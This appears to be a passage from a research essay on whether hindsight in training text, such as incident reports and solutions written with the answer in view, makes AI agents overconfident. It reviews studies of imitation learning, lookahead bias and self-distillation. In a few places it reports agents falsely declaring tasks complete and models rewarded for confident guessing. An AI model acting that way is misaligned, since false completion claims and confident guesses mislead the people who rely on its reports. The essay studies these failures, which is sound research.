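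A false belief can lead to skipped checks too. Suppose engineers write up more outages with one obvious cause because these are easier to describe, and the agent comes to think the release is 98% likely to be to blame when the true probability is 60%. The agent estimates that undoing the release at once is worth 9.4 and checking first is worth 9, so it skips the check and actually averages −2. It behaves much like an agent that has simply copied the reported repairs. A researcher could tell them apart by asking the agent, before it acts, how likely the release is to be the cause. An answer of 60% would point to copying, and 98% to a distorted belief.

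### Writing without doubt

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and each sentence becomes part of the input for the next. Writing "maybe" or "wait" therefore makes a model more likely to consider another cause in the next sentence. A model that learned to write about outages from authors who no longer had any doubts may use these words less often during an outage, when it still needs to consider other causes.

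In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) review a training method with a similar effect. One copy of a model attempts a maths problem. A second copy, which also has the solution, scores each word of the attempt, and training moves the first copy towards words the second scores highly. The second copy gives low scores to words like "wait" and "maybe", because it already has the solution and has nothing to work out. The first copy then drops these words, although it still has to search for the answer on its own. Experiments have found that this can reduce accuracy, at least in some models. Incident reports would presumably have a weaker effect, because they only lack hesitation, whereas the scoring penalises it.

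Once a model has written a firm diagnosis, it may also take its own words as evidence. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is opens the right box. A program trained on many such rounds never sees what the expert was told, but it learns correctly that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. Now the program has to choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it will be certain of finding the prize, when the true chance is one half:

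$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad P(\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the program chose action $a$ without the expert's information. Such a choice gives no evidence of where the prize is, so the program can learn only from what it finds in the box.

The same error can persist despite contrary evidence. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A program imitating the expert starts by giving each machine a 20% probability of being the best, and happens to try the third. If it mistakes its own choice for the expert's, Bayes' rule raises the third machine's probability to 60%. If the machine then pays nothing, the probability falls only to 33%, which is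 still higher than at the start. Without the mistake, it would be about 8%. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each version of the program. The version that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine in two of them, while the corrected version ended up favouring the best machine in all three.

In the payment outage, a model might write "the database is corrupted" as a 40% guess. In its training text, people who wrote such a sentence had usually confirmed it. If the model treats its own sentence as confirmed too, it becomes nearly certain and starts repairing records that are probably healthy, for an average result of −8. Unlike plain copying, this mechanism predicts overconfidence, because the agent becomes more confident after naming a cause even though it has learned nothing new. One test would be to put the same diagnosis in two versions of the record, as the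 agent's own earlier statement in one and a colleague's unconfirmed guess in the other, and compare the probabilities the agent then gives.

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) produced the effect in a small language-model-style network. They trained it on games in which experts opened a padlock by setting 15 switches. The first ten settings were the same in every game, and the last five changed from game to game. The experts always had the full code, so they never needed a second try. The network could learn the first ten settings but not the last five, and it learned to expect the lock to open once it had set the last five, whether or not they were right. More training on the same games would not have helped, because the lock always opened for the experts.

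The size of the error depends on what else the model can observe. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, imagine a self-driving car trained on drivers who had heard the weather forecast and slowed down for ice. The car might infer from its own speed that there is no ice. They expect the error to be small when most of the evidence comes from the surroundings, and large when most of it comes from the demonstrator's decisions, as when the demonstrator is consistent and the surroundings are noisy. Incident reports seem to fit the second case fairly well, since they usually give the right cause and live logs are often ambiguous.

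Learning to predict other people can also make an agent too timid. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose next, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that imitates those winners will therefore usually start with a heart, although it could win every game by choosing three diamonds. Similarly, if most people in a model's training text failed at a difficult five-step repair, the model might avoid that repair even if it could carry out all five steps.

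### Is a report a demonstration?

The policy-averaging result concerns a learner trained to produce the teacher's action from what the learner can see. A model that predicts the next word of an incident report has a different task, because its input usually includes the cause, stated in the opening lines. From "the release caused the outage, so we undid it", the model can correctly learn to undo the release when the release is the cause. The imitation gap arises only if the model also learns to undo the release when nobody has established the cause. Reports often contain advice as well, and a closing recommendation to test whether the old version can read the new records teaches readers to check.

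This is a good reason to doubt that the gap follows from reading reports. It is less reassuring about the later stages of training, when developers may show a model a situation and then the right action. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) notes that language agents trained on expert demonstrations never see what happens when they act differently from the expert, so they are less able to recover from errors. If a company cut each incident report down to the alert and the repair that worked, then trained an agent on those pairs, it would nearly recreate Poisoned Doors.

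A model may also learn to infer what an author knew when writing. A heading such as "post-incident review", the past tense and a cause in the first paragraph all mark a text as retrospective. Live logs look different, and a good predictor should continue them with the questions an engineer would ask while still looking for the cause. To learn this, the model needs enough text written during incidents, which is probably scarce for outages like the one in the example.

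Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, derive conditions under which a learner can match a better-informed demonstrator. In one of their examples, a self-driving car learns from a human driver who reacts to horns that the car cannot hear. The car can still drive as well as the human if its cameras show the traffic ahead, behind and to the side, because they capture everything the driver learns from the horns. Without the side cameras, its expected score drops from 1 to 0.5. Robert and Qader draw a similar rule from robotics, that hidden information does no harm if the learner can reconstruct it from what it perceives.

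More capable models may be better at working out missing information for themselves. Hossain and colleagues took failed attempts at maths problems, cut them off partway and had a model continue from there. A model with 1.7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) reached the right answer 37% of the time without the written solution and 77% of the time with it. For a model with 4 billion, the figures were 50% and 67%, so the advantage of having the solution shrank from 40 percentage points to 17. But unlike a maths problem, an outage may not come with all the information needed to solve it. If the fault lies with the bank and the bank hasn't reported it, a larger model can't work that out from the shop's own logs and can at best recognise that it needs to ask.

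### Could trial and error bring the checks back?

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. This is probably the best reply to all three worries, since an agent that practises on simulated outages and gets −4.4 for copying and 9 for checking has a strong incentive to check. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* similarly argues that overconfident agents earn less reward. Developers can also score a model's stated probabilities directly, as they do when training models on forecasting questions whose answers are already known.

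Douglas and colleagues retrained their padlock network on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. Their measure of the false expectation, which compares the predicted chance that the lock is open with the true chance, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. But the network still had no way to find out the last five settings, and its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. An agent in an outage usually can find out more, so this kind of practice should help it more than it helped the network.

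They also prove, for simple games, that repeatedly retraining a model on its own successful attempts eventually produces the best possible policy. The proof assumes that the model initially gives every action some chance, but in practice that chance may be too small to matter. When Weihs and colleagues followed imitation with reinforcement learning or combined the two in fixed proportions, the agents still scored only −0.17 in Poisoned Doors. An agent that begins by copying the teacher has to unlearn its habit of opening the free doors and then find the code by chance. A practising agent will soon try a single query to the bank's status page, but it is much less likely to find a twelve-step diagnosis that is rewarded only at the last step.

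The score also has to make checking worthwhile. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models keep producing confident falsehoods because most evaluations reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. An outage exercise could easily have the same flaw. If it awards one point for the right repair and nothing for any other response, blaming the release earns 0.6 points on average, while handing the problem to a human earns none.

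An agent can learn to act too hastily if the exercises are too easy, even when wrong repairs lower its score. With the payoffs used above, checking first stops being worthwhile once the release is to blame in more than 97% of the simulated outages. An agent trained on those outages would learn to undo the release immediately, regardless of what it had read.

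## Do language models show hindsight bias and outcome bias?

All the mechanisms in the last section operate during training, which outsiders can rarely inspect. Repeating Fischhoff's experiment on a finished model is easier. The results depend heavily on how the model knows the outcome. Models are bad at setting aside outcomes they remember from training, but when the outcome appears only in the question, several current models seem able to set it aside and may even overcorrect.

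### Asking a model to forget

Real forecasts take months or years to resolve, which makes it slow to measure how well a model forecasts. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers can instead use old questions and tell the model to forget what has happened since.

In one study, nine models released in 2024 and 2025 answered 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest knowledge cutoff of any of the nine, so every model had probably seen the answers in training. The other 276 had resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model could have seen those answers. The models answered with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the instruction worked, models given it would do about equally well on both sets.

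The models did much better on questions whose answers they could remember. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores overall, with 91% closed for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress. If so, knowledge of wars and large disasters should be among the hardest to suppress.

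The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers compared how well people did on the two sets, using only forecasts from the first two weeks of each question.

| Average Brier score | Questions the models could remember | Questions no model could know |
|---|---|---|
| People on Metaculus | 0.232 | 0.243 |
| The nine models | 0.11 | 0.24 |

People found the two sets about equally difficult. A second check used questions from the last quarter of 2024, after the training cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 but before that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 on them and DeepSeek 0.136 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions whose answers neither model could know (0.21 against 0.23). The paper gives DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, so its training data may not cover the last few weeks of the quarter.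 If so, the results would, if anything, underestimate its advantage from memory.

Having the models write out their reasoning first made little difference once they had the instruction. Three of the nine were "reasoning" models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. These kept a larger gap than the other six, at 0.086 against 0.064 when answering directly and 0.097 against 0.067 when reasoning first. With only three such models, the difference could come from something else about them. Their written reasoning referred to events after the cutoff slightly less often, though, with 98.8% of it containing no such reference.

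Sometimes the leak was obvious. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, evidence that the instruction ruled out. Other cases are less clear. When asked about a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that such ceasefires were rare and that a rough starting point might be 10 to 20%, then gave a 4% chance. The drop could be good judgment or leaked knowledge, and the reasoning doesn't show which.

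This makes hindsight hard to detect by reading what a model writes. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI, counts a decision as "hindsight reliance" when it explicitly relies on evidence that was not yet available, and treats the count as a lower bound. Li and colleagues' results suggest the true figure could be much higher. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also found that models often draw on later events despite an explicit cutoff.

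### Memory that looks like foresight

Economists call it "lookahead bias" when later knowledge leaks into a forecast. *DatedGPT* (Yan and Tang) cites a model that was asked to predict companies' risks for 2020 from their 2019 earnings calls. It mentioned "COVID-19" in 6.8% of its answers, though the term did not exist when the calls took place. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) also found evidence of the bias when models predicted election winners from candidates' biographies.

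Most leaks are less blatant, so *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) proposes a statistical test for them. One of its examples is a headline from July 28, 2020, about a loan to Kodak for making drug ingredients. A model might infer from the headline that the loan was good for the share price. It might also have been trained on the next day's news, which reported that the shares had risen 318%.

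The test relies on how familiar the headline is to the model. Gao and colleagues take the 20% of words (or pieces of words) in the text that the model found least predictable, and average the probabilities it gave them. A model that has seen a text before tends to find even its odd words less surprising. In simplified form, they then fit

$$r = a + b\,\hat{\mu} + c\,L + d\,(\hat{\mu}\times L) + e$$

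where $r$ is the next day's return on the stock, $\hat{\mu}$ is the model's prediction, $L$ is familiarity and $e$ is whatever the equation fails to explain. A positive $d$ means that the model predicts better when it knows the text, which points to memory.

For Meta's Llama 3.3, a prediction one standard deviation more optimistic was associated with a return 0.197 percentage points higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in familiarity strengthened that relationship by 0.077 points, or more than a third. When the researchers tested an older model, Llama 2, on headlines published after its release, familiarity no longer made a detectable difference. They also found that familiarity had a similar strengthening effect in forecasts of companies' capital spending.

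A company that tested its emergency agent on famous past outages could make the same mistake, and would probably overestimate the agent. Using obscure cases doesn't entirely solve the problem, because a text written afterwards can give away the answer even to a model that has never seen it. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) had four fairly small models choose among 50 groups of diagnoses for 1,053 emergency patients. The models were right 25.4% of the time when given what the hospital recorded on arrival and the patient's existing medical history. They were right 39.7% of the time when given a summary of the kind that benchmarks use, which one of the four models had written from the later records, and 45.3% when given the history from the discharge notes.

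Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version left the gap unchanged. Much of the help seems to come from which symptoms the text mentions, similar to how the choice of facts slanted the Wikipedia articles. But patients may have told a doctor about some of those symptoms at the bedside, and the arrival record may have left them out. Zhu and colleagues therefore call the gap an upper bound on the effect of hindsight.

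### Giving the model an ending

In all these studies, the extra information was true and made the models more accurate. Fischhoff gave most of his students false endings, so he could see how much any ending changed their estimates. Very few researchers seem to have tested models from 2025 or 2026 this way.

The closest study is a preregistered experiment by Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. It used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. A model first estimated how likely each outcome was. In separate sessions, it was told that one outcome had happened, then asked to ignore this and give the estimate it would have made from the situation alone. Jhang did this for both outcomes and averaged the change from the first estimate.

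Hindsight bias would have raised the estimates. Jhang ran the experiment on five models and registered a test for a rise on three of them: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates fell slightly in all three. Based on the statistical bounds, the fall was at least 1.2 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.8 for Claude. For Gemini, it was at least 0.3 points on a low reasoning setting and 2.4 on a high one. A similar instruction had hardly helped Fischhoff's students. Because Jhang's registered test was for a rise, the fall is only a descriptive result.

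The instruction had some effect, unlike the judge's warning in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge case. When Jhang left it out but kept the rest of the question, Claude's estimates rose by 3.9 points and Gemini's, on the high setting, by 0.85 points. Asking Gemini on that setting for five weighted estimates instead of one also moved the result 4.5 points towards hindsight bias. Because the format of the question can change the result this much, a single experiment can't settle whether these models have the bias.

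Other results do point towards hindsight bias. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, cites Almeida and colleagues (2024), who repeated an experiment on legal responsibility and found much larger hindsight effects in models than in people. The models were from 2023, and repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from many people, which can exaggerate an effect. Both Nakayashiki and Jhang also cite Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who found that models' judgments shifted in a way consistent with hindsight when the models were given a patient's complete timeline. A complete timeline contains much more than the ending, so the two designs may measure different things.

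In the largest survey, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, with 1,000 tests per bias. Every bias appeared in at least some of the models. Malberg and colleagues think models probably pick up human biases through training, which is close to the worry about training on crisis accounts. But they tested the models only after training, and such tests can't show where a bias came from.

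### Lessons from bad luck

Baron and Hershey's story about the heart operation still produces outcome bias in people. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, the average rating of the physician's decision was 1.66 when the patient lived and 0.88 when he died. Published attempts to repeat the experiment on current models seem to be rare. Nakayashiki tested a question more relevant to agents, whether one piece of bad luck makes them abandon a good choice.

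The experiment used 256 invented office tasks, such as exporting sales records, each with two tools that could do the job. In a log of several hundred runs, one tool succeeded 80 to 93% of the time and the other 50 to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent had used one of the tools and either succeeded or failed by chance. A model read that run and wrote a lesson for the future. A fresh session of the same model was then given the full log, the previous result and one saved note, and chose a tool for the next run. Nakayashiki ran this on 11 models and collected about 90,000 answers.

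| Saved note, after the better tool failed by chance | How often models chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| A lesson written from a success | 0.4% |
| A lesson written from the failure | 11.6% |
| The same, but the writer had to judge the decision by what was known beforehand | 7.5% |
| A lesson written under a neutral instruction that allowed "no change" | 3.1% |

News of the failure alone hardly affected the models, but people do worse on a similar problem. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, describes an experiment in which people imagined driving a taxi to the airport. One route made 11% of drivers late and the other made 15% late. The share of people who switched from the better route to the worse one was 32 percentage points higher after they got stuck behind a truck than after a smooth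 trip. The difference was 10 points among people who saw advice from Gemini 2.5 Flash, although 30% of that group dropped out, compared with 6% of those without AI.

In Nakayashiki's experiment, the trouble came from writing up the failure. The writing instruction, taken from an existing memory system for agents, ReasoningBank, was to explain why the attempt failed and how to prevent a repeat. That wording implies that somebody did something wrong. Incident reports usually start from the same assumption, so an engineer writing one after an unlucky outage could easily recommend abandoning a sound procedure.

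The models differed widely around this average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool, whichever result the better tool had produced and whether they had read the lesson or the irrelevant fact. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading its lesson from the failure. Since each model read lessons it had written itself, Qwen's errors could come from how it wrote the lesson or how it interpreted it. Opus wrote in one of its lessons that "one failure is expected variance".

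Some of the switching may also have been reasonable. In half the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and there the lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points. The other half had no such statement, so a recent failure might have meant that the tool was broken, and the effect was about 18 points. The lessons made some models too quick to give up a good tool, but lucky successes did almost no harm. Models chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time after a lucky success, compared with 0.3% with an irrelevant note.

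Nakayashiki showed the model a single lesson when it had to choose. Training on thousands of such lessons could have a stronger effect, or a weaker one if the lessons contradict each other.

### When there is nothing to remember

An agent can't remember how a new outage ends, so models' failure to ignore endings they remember doesn't by itself mean the agent will be overconfident. The most relevant evidence from Li and colleagues is how the models did on 276 questions whose answers they couldn't have known. They averaged 0.24, about the same as people and barely better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Most of their apparent skill on the older questions had come from memory.

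A score of 0.24 is compatible with overconfidence but doesn't establish it. A forecaster who always gives 80% to the answer she favours and is right two-thirds of the time is overconfident, and she scores 0.24. The perfectly calibrated forecaster described earlier, who always says 60%, gets the same score.

The examples that Li and colleagues print look more like the calibrated forecaster. When asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 67%, citing a rate of about one new signatory a month. No country signed, but 67% was a defensible forecast. The same model's certainty about NATO seems to have come from having memorized the answer, and it didn't carry over to a similar question about an event the model had no information about. But two examples prove very little, and a forecasting tournament is calmer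 than an outage. None of these researchers varied how much hindsight the models had read in training either, so the results don't show whether less of it would have improved the forecasts.

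## Does changing the training text change how models handle uncertainty?

Finding out whether hindsight in training text affects a model requires changing only the text, and nobody appears to have done that with accounts of crises. The closest experiments use maths problems. Small models trained on solutions written with access to the answer express less doubt, and in most of these experiments they solve fewer unfamiliar problems. A later experiment found a similar failure in agents that operate software. It is less clear that incident reports would have this effect, because most state the cause, whereas these experiments hid the answer from the model during training.

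### Learning from a copy that has the answer

These experiments use self-distillation, the method in which one copy of a model attempts a problem and a second copy, which also has the solution, scores each word. Researchers call the first copy the student and the second the teacher. Training moves the student's probabilities for the next word towards the teacher's by reducing the quantity

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big)$$

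where $x$ is the problem, $c$ is the solution and $y_{<t}$ is the attempt so far. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. The student never receives $c$, so this is a version of the imitation gap.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied how self-distillation affects "epistemic verbalization", their term for a model putting its uncertainty into words, as in "Wait, is that correct?" They counted occurrences of ten words that usually signal it, including "wait", "maybe", "perhaps" and "check".

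The first experiment varied how much of the answer a model had. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek worked on 100 problems that it got right at most half the time.

| What the model had | Correct | Average length (words or pieces of words) | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Also the final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
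| Also an answer it had written earlier with the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Also the full solution, including the working | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter answers explain only part of the drop in doubt words, because their rate also fell, from about 14 to under 5 per 1,000 words or word pieces.

The next experiment most closely matches the concern about incident reports. Kim and colleagues trained the same model on either 800 correct answers it had written without seeing the solution or 800 it had written with the full solution. They then tested it on new problems without giving it the solutions.

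| Test | Before training | Trained on answers written without the solution | Trained on answers written with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

All the training answers were correct, so the damage came from how the model had written them. But the answers it wrote with the solution in view were about a sixth as long as the others, and the model may simply have learned to stop too early.

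Kim and colleagues tried to narrow down the cause in two ways. First, they kept the self-distillation method the same and changed only what the teacher was given. The student's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% when the teacher had the full solution, and by less when it had just the write-up. Second, they trained the model without a teacher, using reinforcement learning with a penalty on the ten doubt words. Its scores fell again, though not as far. This is good evidence that losing the doubt words causes some of the harm, but it doesn't fully separate that effect from the effect of shorter answers, because the penalty also reduced answer length.

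The model's internal uncertainty changed along with its wording. Its average entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities over possible next words, fell from 0.378 to 0.248 after self-distillation. That is close to the 0.218 that the untrained model averaged in a separate comparison when it was given the solution. Entropy doesn't measure calibration, though, and none of these tests had a model estimate how likely it was to be right.

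### Removing doubt without giving the answer

In a companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed expressions of doubt without supplying any solution. They told five models to proceed "without expressing uncertainty or doubt", collected 800 correct answers from each, and trained each model on its own answers.

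| Model | AIME 2024 problems solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 24 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 15 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

Qwen3-8B-Base's fall from 16.7% to 3.3% is a loss of only four correct answers because the test has so few problems. Robert and Qader warn that two runs of the same model on such a test can differ by as much as 15 points. The larger DeepSeek model's fall from 80.0% to 43.3% is too large to attribute to that variation, and all five models got worse. The table lacks a control group trained on 800 ordinary answers, but the earlier paper had one for the smaller DeepSeek model, which lost less than four points in that control.

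Doubt seems to help reasoning models even though it is usually unnecessary. When models in the companion study questioned a step without having hit an obvious error, they were on the wrong track only about a quarter of the time. But when Kim and colleagues cut off failed attempts partway and inserted a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?", about 15% of those attempts went on to reach the right answer. An unnecessary check only adds text in maths, but more payments fail during one in the payment outage, so the best amount of doubt may well be lower there.

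Adding doubt to the training text doesn't reliably help either. Training on 800 solutions full of hesitation ("wait" appeared an average of 77 times in each) multiplied some models' scores by up to 2.6 but made other models much worse. Before training, the models that got worse had assigned very low probabilities to words like "wait" where they appeared in the solutions.

### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

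Self-distillation can also help. On a set of 2,400 chemistry questions, it raised scores while shortening the answers. Those questions came in only six types, and the test questions were of the same six.

Kim and colleagues suspected that this variety was the deciding factor, so they trained models on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 maths problems. Models trained by self-distillation on 128 or fewer problems quickly scored high on those problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. On competition problems outside the training set, the same models did worse than before training, and those trained on the fewest problems declined the most. Ordinary reinforcement learning showed the opposite pattern, with more training problems leading to better results on new ones and more expressions of doubt.

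If outages work the same way, an agent trained on tidy reports might fix common faults faster and do badly on rare ones. A company that tested it on common faults would see only the improvement.

### Later experiments

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that scores fell in all five reasoning models they trained this way. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 37.2% to 30.8% across three competitions. They also trained that model with a larger teacher. Its score rose to 39.2% when the teacher had only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the same teacher also had the solution. This is a cleaner test than the 800 answers because both cases used the same training method and length limits.

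Across the five models, words associated with checking, such as "verify", became about a sixth less frequent per 1,000 words or pieces of words. Words for hedging and backtracking declined by less than 5%. Kaur and colleagues do not claim that these changes caused the lower scores. The trained models matched or beat the originals when answer length was tightly limited, and did worse when they had room to think for longer. Some emergencies also leave little room to think, and a model that settles quickly could do better in those.

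In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) had the teacher reason at length while the student practised giving direct answers. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved substantially whether or not the teacher had the solution, but they improved more when it didn't, by 15 and 9 percentage points respectively. When the researchers tested the students with long reasoning switched on, the teacher's access to the solution made little consistent difference. Similarly, Kaur and colleagues found that their training did no harm on average when the student practised without long reasoning. So the damage from hidden information is clearest when training changes the reasoning itself.

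Qiu and Agarwal also found that having the solution didn't help the teacher spot mistakes. The teacher could often rescue an attempt that had gone wrong, but when asked whether the work so far was correct, it flagged only 13 to 26% of the flawed passages. Similarly, an incident reviewer who knows the cause may be able to write the right repair without seeing where the responders' reasoning failed.

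Researchers disagree about which information does the most harm when given to a teacher. Robert and Qader tentatively rank the final answer alone as the riskiest, but Kaur and colleagues found that a full worked solution did more harm.

### When the model has to act

Nearly all of this evidence comes from maths, and the largest model had 32 billion parameters. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to an outage, in which agents wrote code to complete tasks across nine simulated apps. When an agent kept failing at a training task, another model read the failed attempts along with a successful one, then wrote a short instruction for next time. That instruction is hindsight, much like the recommendation at the end of an incident report.

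For self-distillation, Su and colleagues gave the instructions only to the teacher. In their own method, they showed the agent the instructions while it practised and rewarded it when it succeeded. All the agents then took the final tests without the instructions. The scores below are averages of eight measures of success.

| Model | Before training | Self-distillation | Trial and error, no instructions | Practice with instructions in view |
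|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.4 | 3.4 | 10.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.3 | 5.3 | 25.6 | 27.4 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.0 | 0.6 | 27.2 | 32.5 |

Self-distillation made every model worse than it was before training. In one example, the agent had to find the most common artist among a user's recommended songs. It looked up playlists instead, declared the task complete before computing anything, and submitted a variable it had never filled in. Training on hidden information caused this premature commitment. Performance also fell on a benchmark of real software faults, where the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate dropped from 4.7% to 2.9%.

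The instructions were sound, since agents that practised with them in view did better than those that practised without them. In most of the successful guided attempts that Su and colleagues examined, only one step depended heavily on the instruction. The agent could have taken the other steps without it, and the reward strengthened those steps too.

A model reading a typical incident report can also see the cause, so the self-distillation results may overstate the danger. They apply better to reports that leave out the cause, or to accounts in which engineers go straight to the right repair before the text gives any reason for it. But Su and colleagues' method also relied on trial and error, so its success doesn't show that reading reports that include the cause is safe on its own.

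### Models that stop at a date

Another way to change the training text is to leave out everything written after a certain date. Economists build such models to prevent lookahead bias, and historians want them for studying how people in the past thought. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes one series, TiMaGPT, which consists of twelve small models trained on news and on reconstructed old versions of Wikipedia articles, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. The German psychologists found early versions of this kind less slanted when the article was about a disaster. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports newer, larger models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, trained on web pages in order of publication, with a copy saved at the end of each year.

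Training a model only on text from before a cutoff date keeps it from learning how later events ended, but the text still contains hindsight about earlier ones. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1931. That text includes more than a decade of writing about the First World War by people who knew who had won. Researchers can use such a model to test behavior without memory of particular later outcomes, but the model may still have learned that wars in general are predictable.

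Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same design on recent web text, but comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of hindsight because their training texts also differ in quality and by a century of subject matter. In separate tests, models trained on conventional machine scans of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Some later knowledge, including details of the Second World War, also leaked into the historical model.

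Most published tests of such models don't measure how they handle uncertainty. Levine and colleagues measured how well their model predicted the wording of descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, and found that it did worse on events after 1930. In *Chronologic* (2026), the same model had the best Brier score on questions about period texts, but writing style strongly affected the results. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) compared models on real-time estimates of economic growth and did not detect an advantage from remembering the outcomes, but the test had little statistical power because it used only 50 quarters of data.

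The order of training text can affect how quickly a model learns updated facts. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) trained small models on identical records, either in chronological order or shuffled. In one comparison, the chronological model needed about 40% fewer training steps to replace an outdated fact. Quick updating would be useful in an outage, but learning a new fact through further training is a different skill from revising a diagnosis when a new log arrives.

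### Could someone rewrite the reports?

If tidy reports cause harm, developers could ask a model to rewrite them as if nobody yet knew the ending. Several results suggest this would work poorly. Kim and colleagues gave a model the solution and asked it to express as much uncertainty as possible. It used 31 doubt words per answer, up from 9, but the same model used 183 when it didn't have the solution. Training with this more hesitant model as the teacher still lowered performance substantially. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tried to get modern models to write convincing period prose. Examples in the prompt weren't enough, and further training produced text that fooled an automated judge but not human readers.

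Human writers have similar trouble, and in experiments by Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst, Wikipedia's rules did not detectably help them. Since the bias depended partly on whether writers had causal information, withholding the ending from them is more promising. A person or a model could receive the logs up to 2:10, write an account, and only then receive the next ten minutes. A model may have memorized the endings of famous disasters, so the method works best with obscure or invented ones.

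### An experiment that would settle more

A direct test would start with several hundred invented outages, each with complete logs and a known cause. Researchers would write up every outage in four versions.

| | Cause stated at the start | Cause stated when the engineers found it |
|---|---|---|
| **Dead ends left out** | The usual tidy report | A tidy timeline |
| **Dead ends kept** | A full investigation report | The outage as it unfolded |

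They would then train identical copies of one model, each on a different version, and test all of them on new simulated outages. Comparing only the usual report with the unfolding account would be simpler but would change two things at once. Results from Su and colleagues suggest that the tidy timeline might be the most harmful version, because the engineers in it act correctly before the text gives them any reason to. If so, a company that only put its reports in chronological order could make its agent worse.

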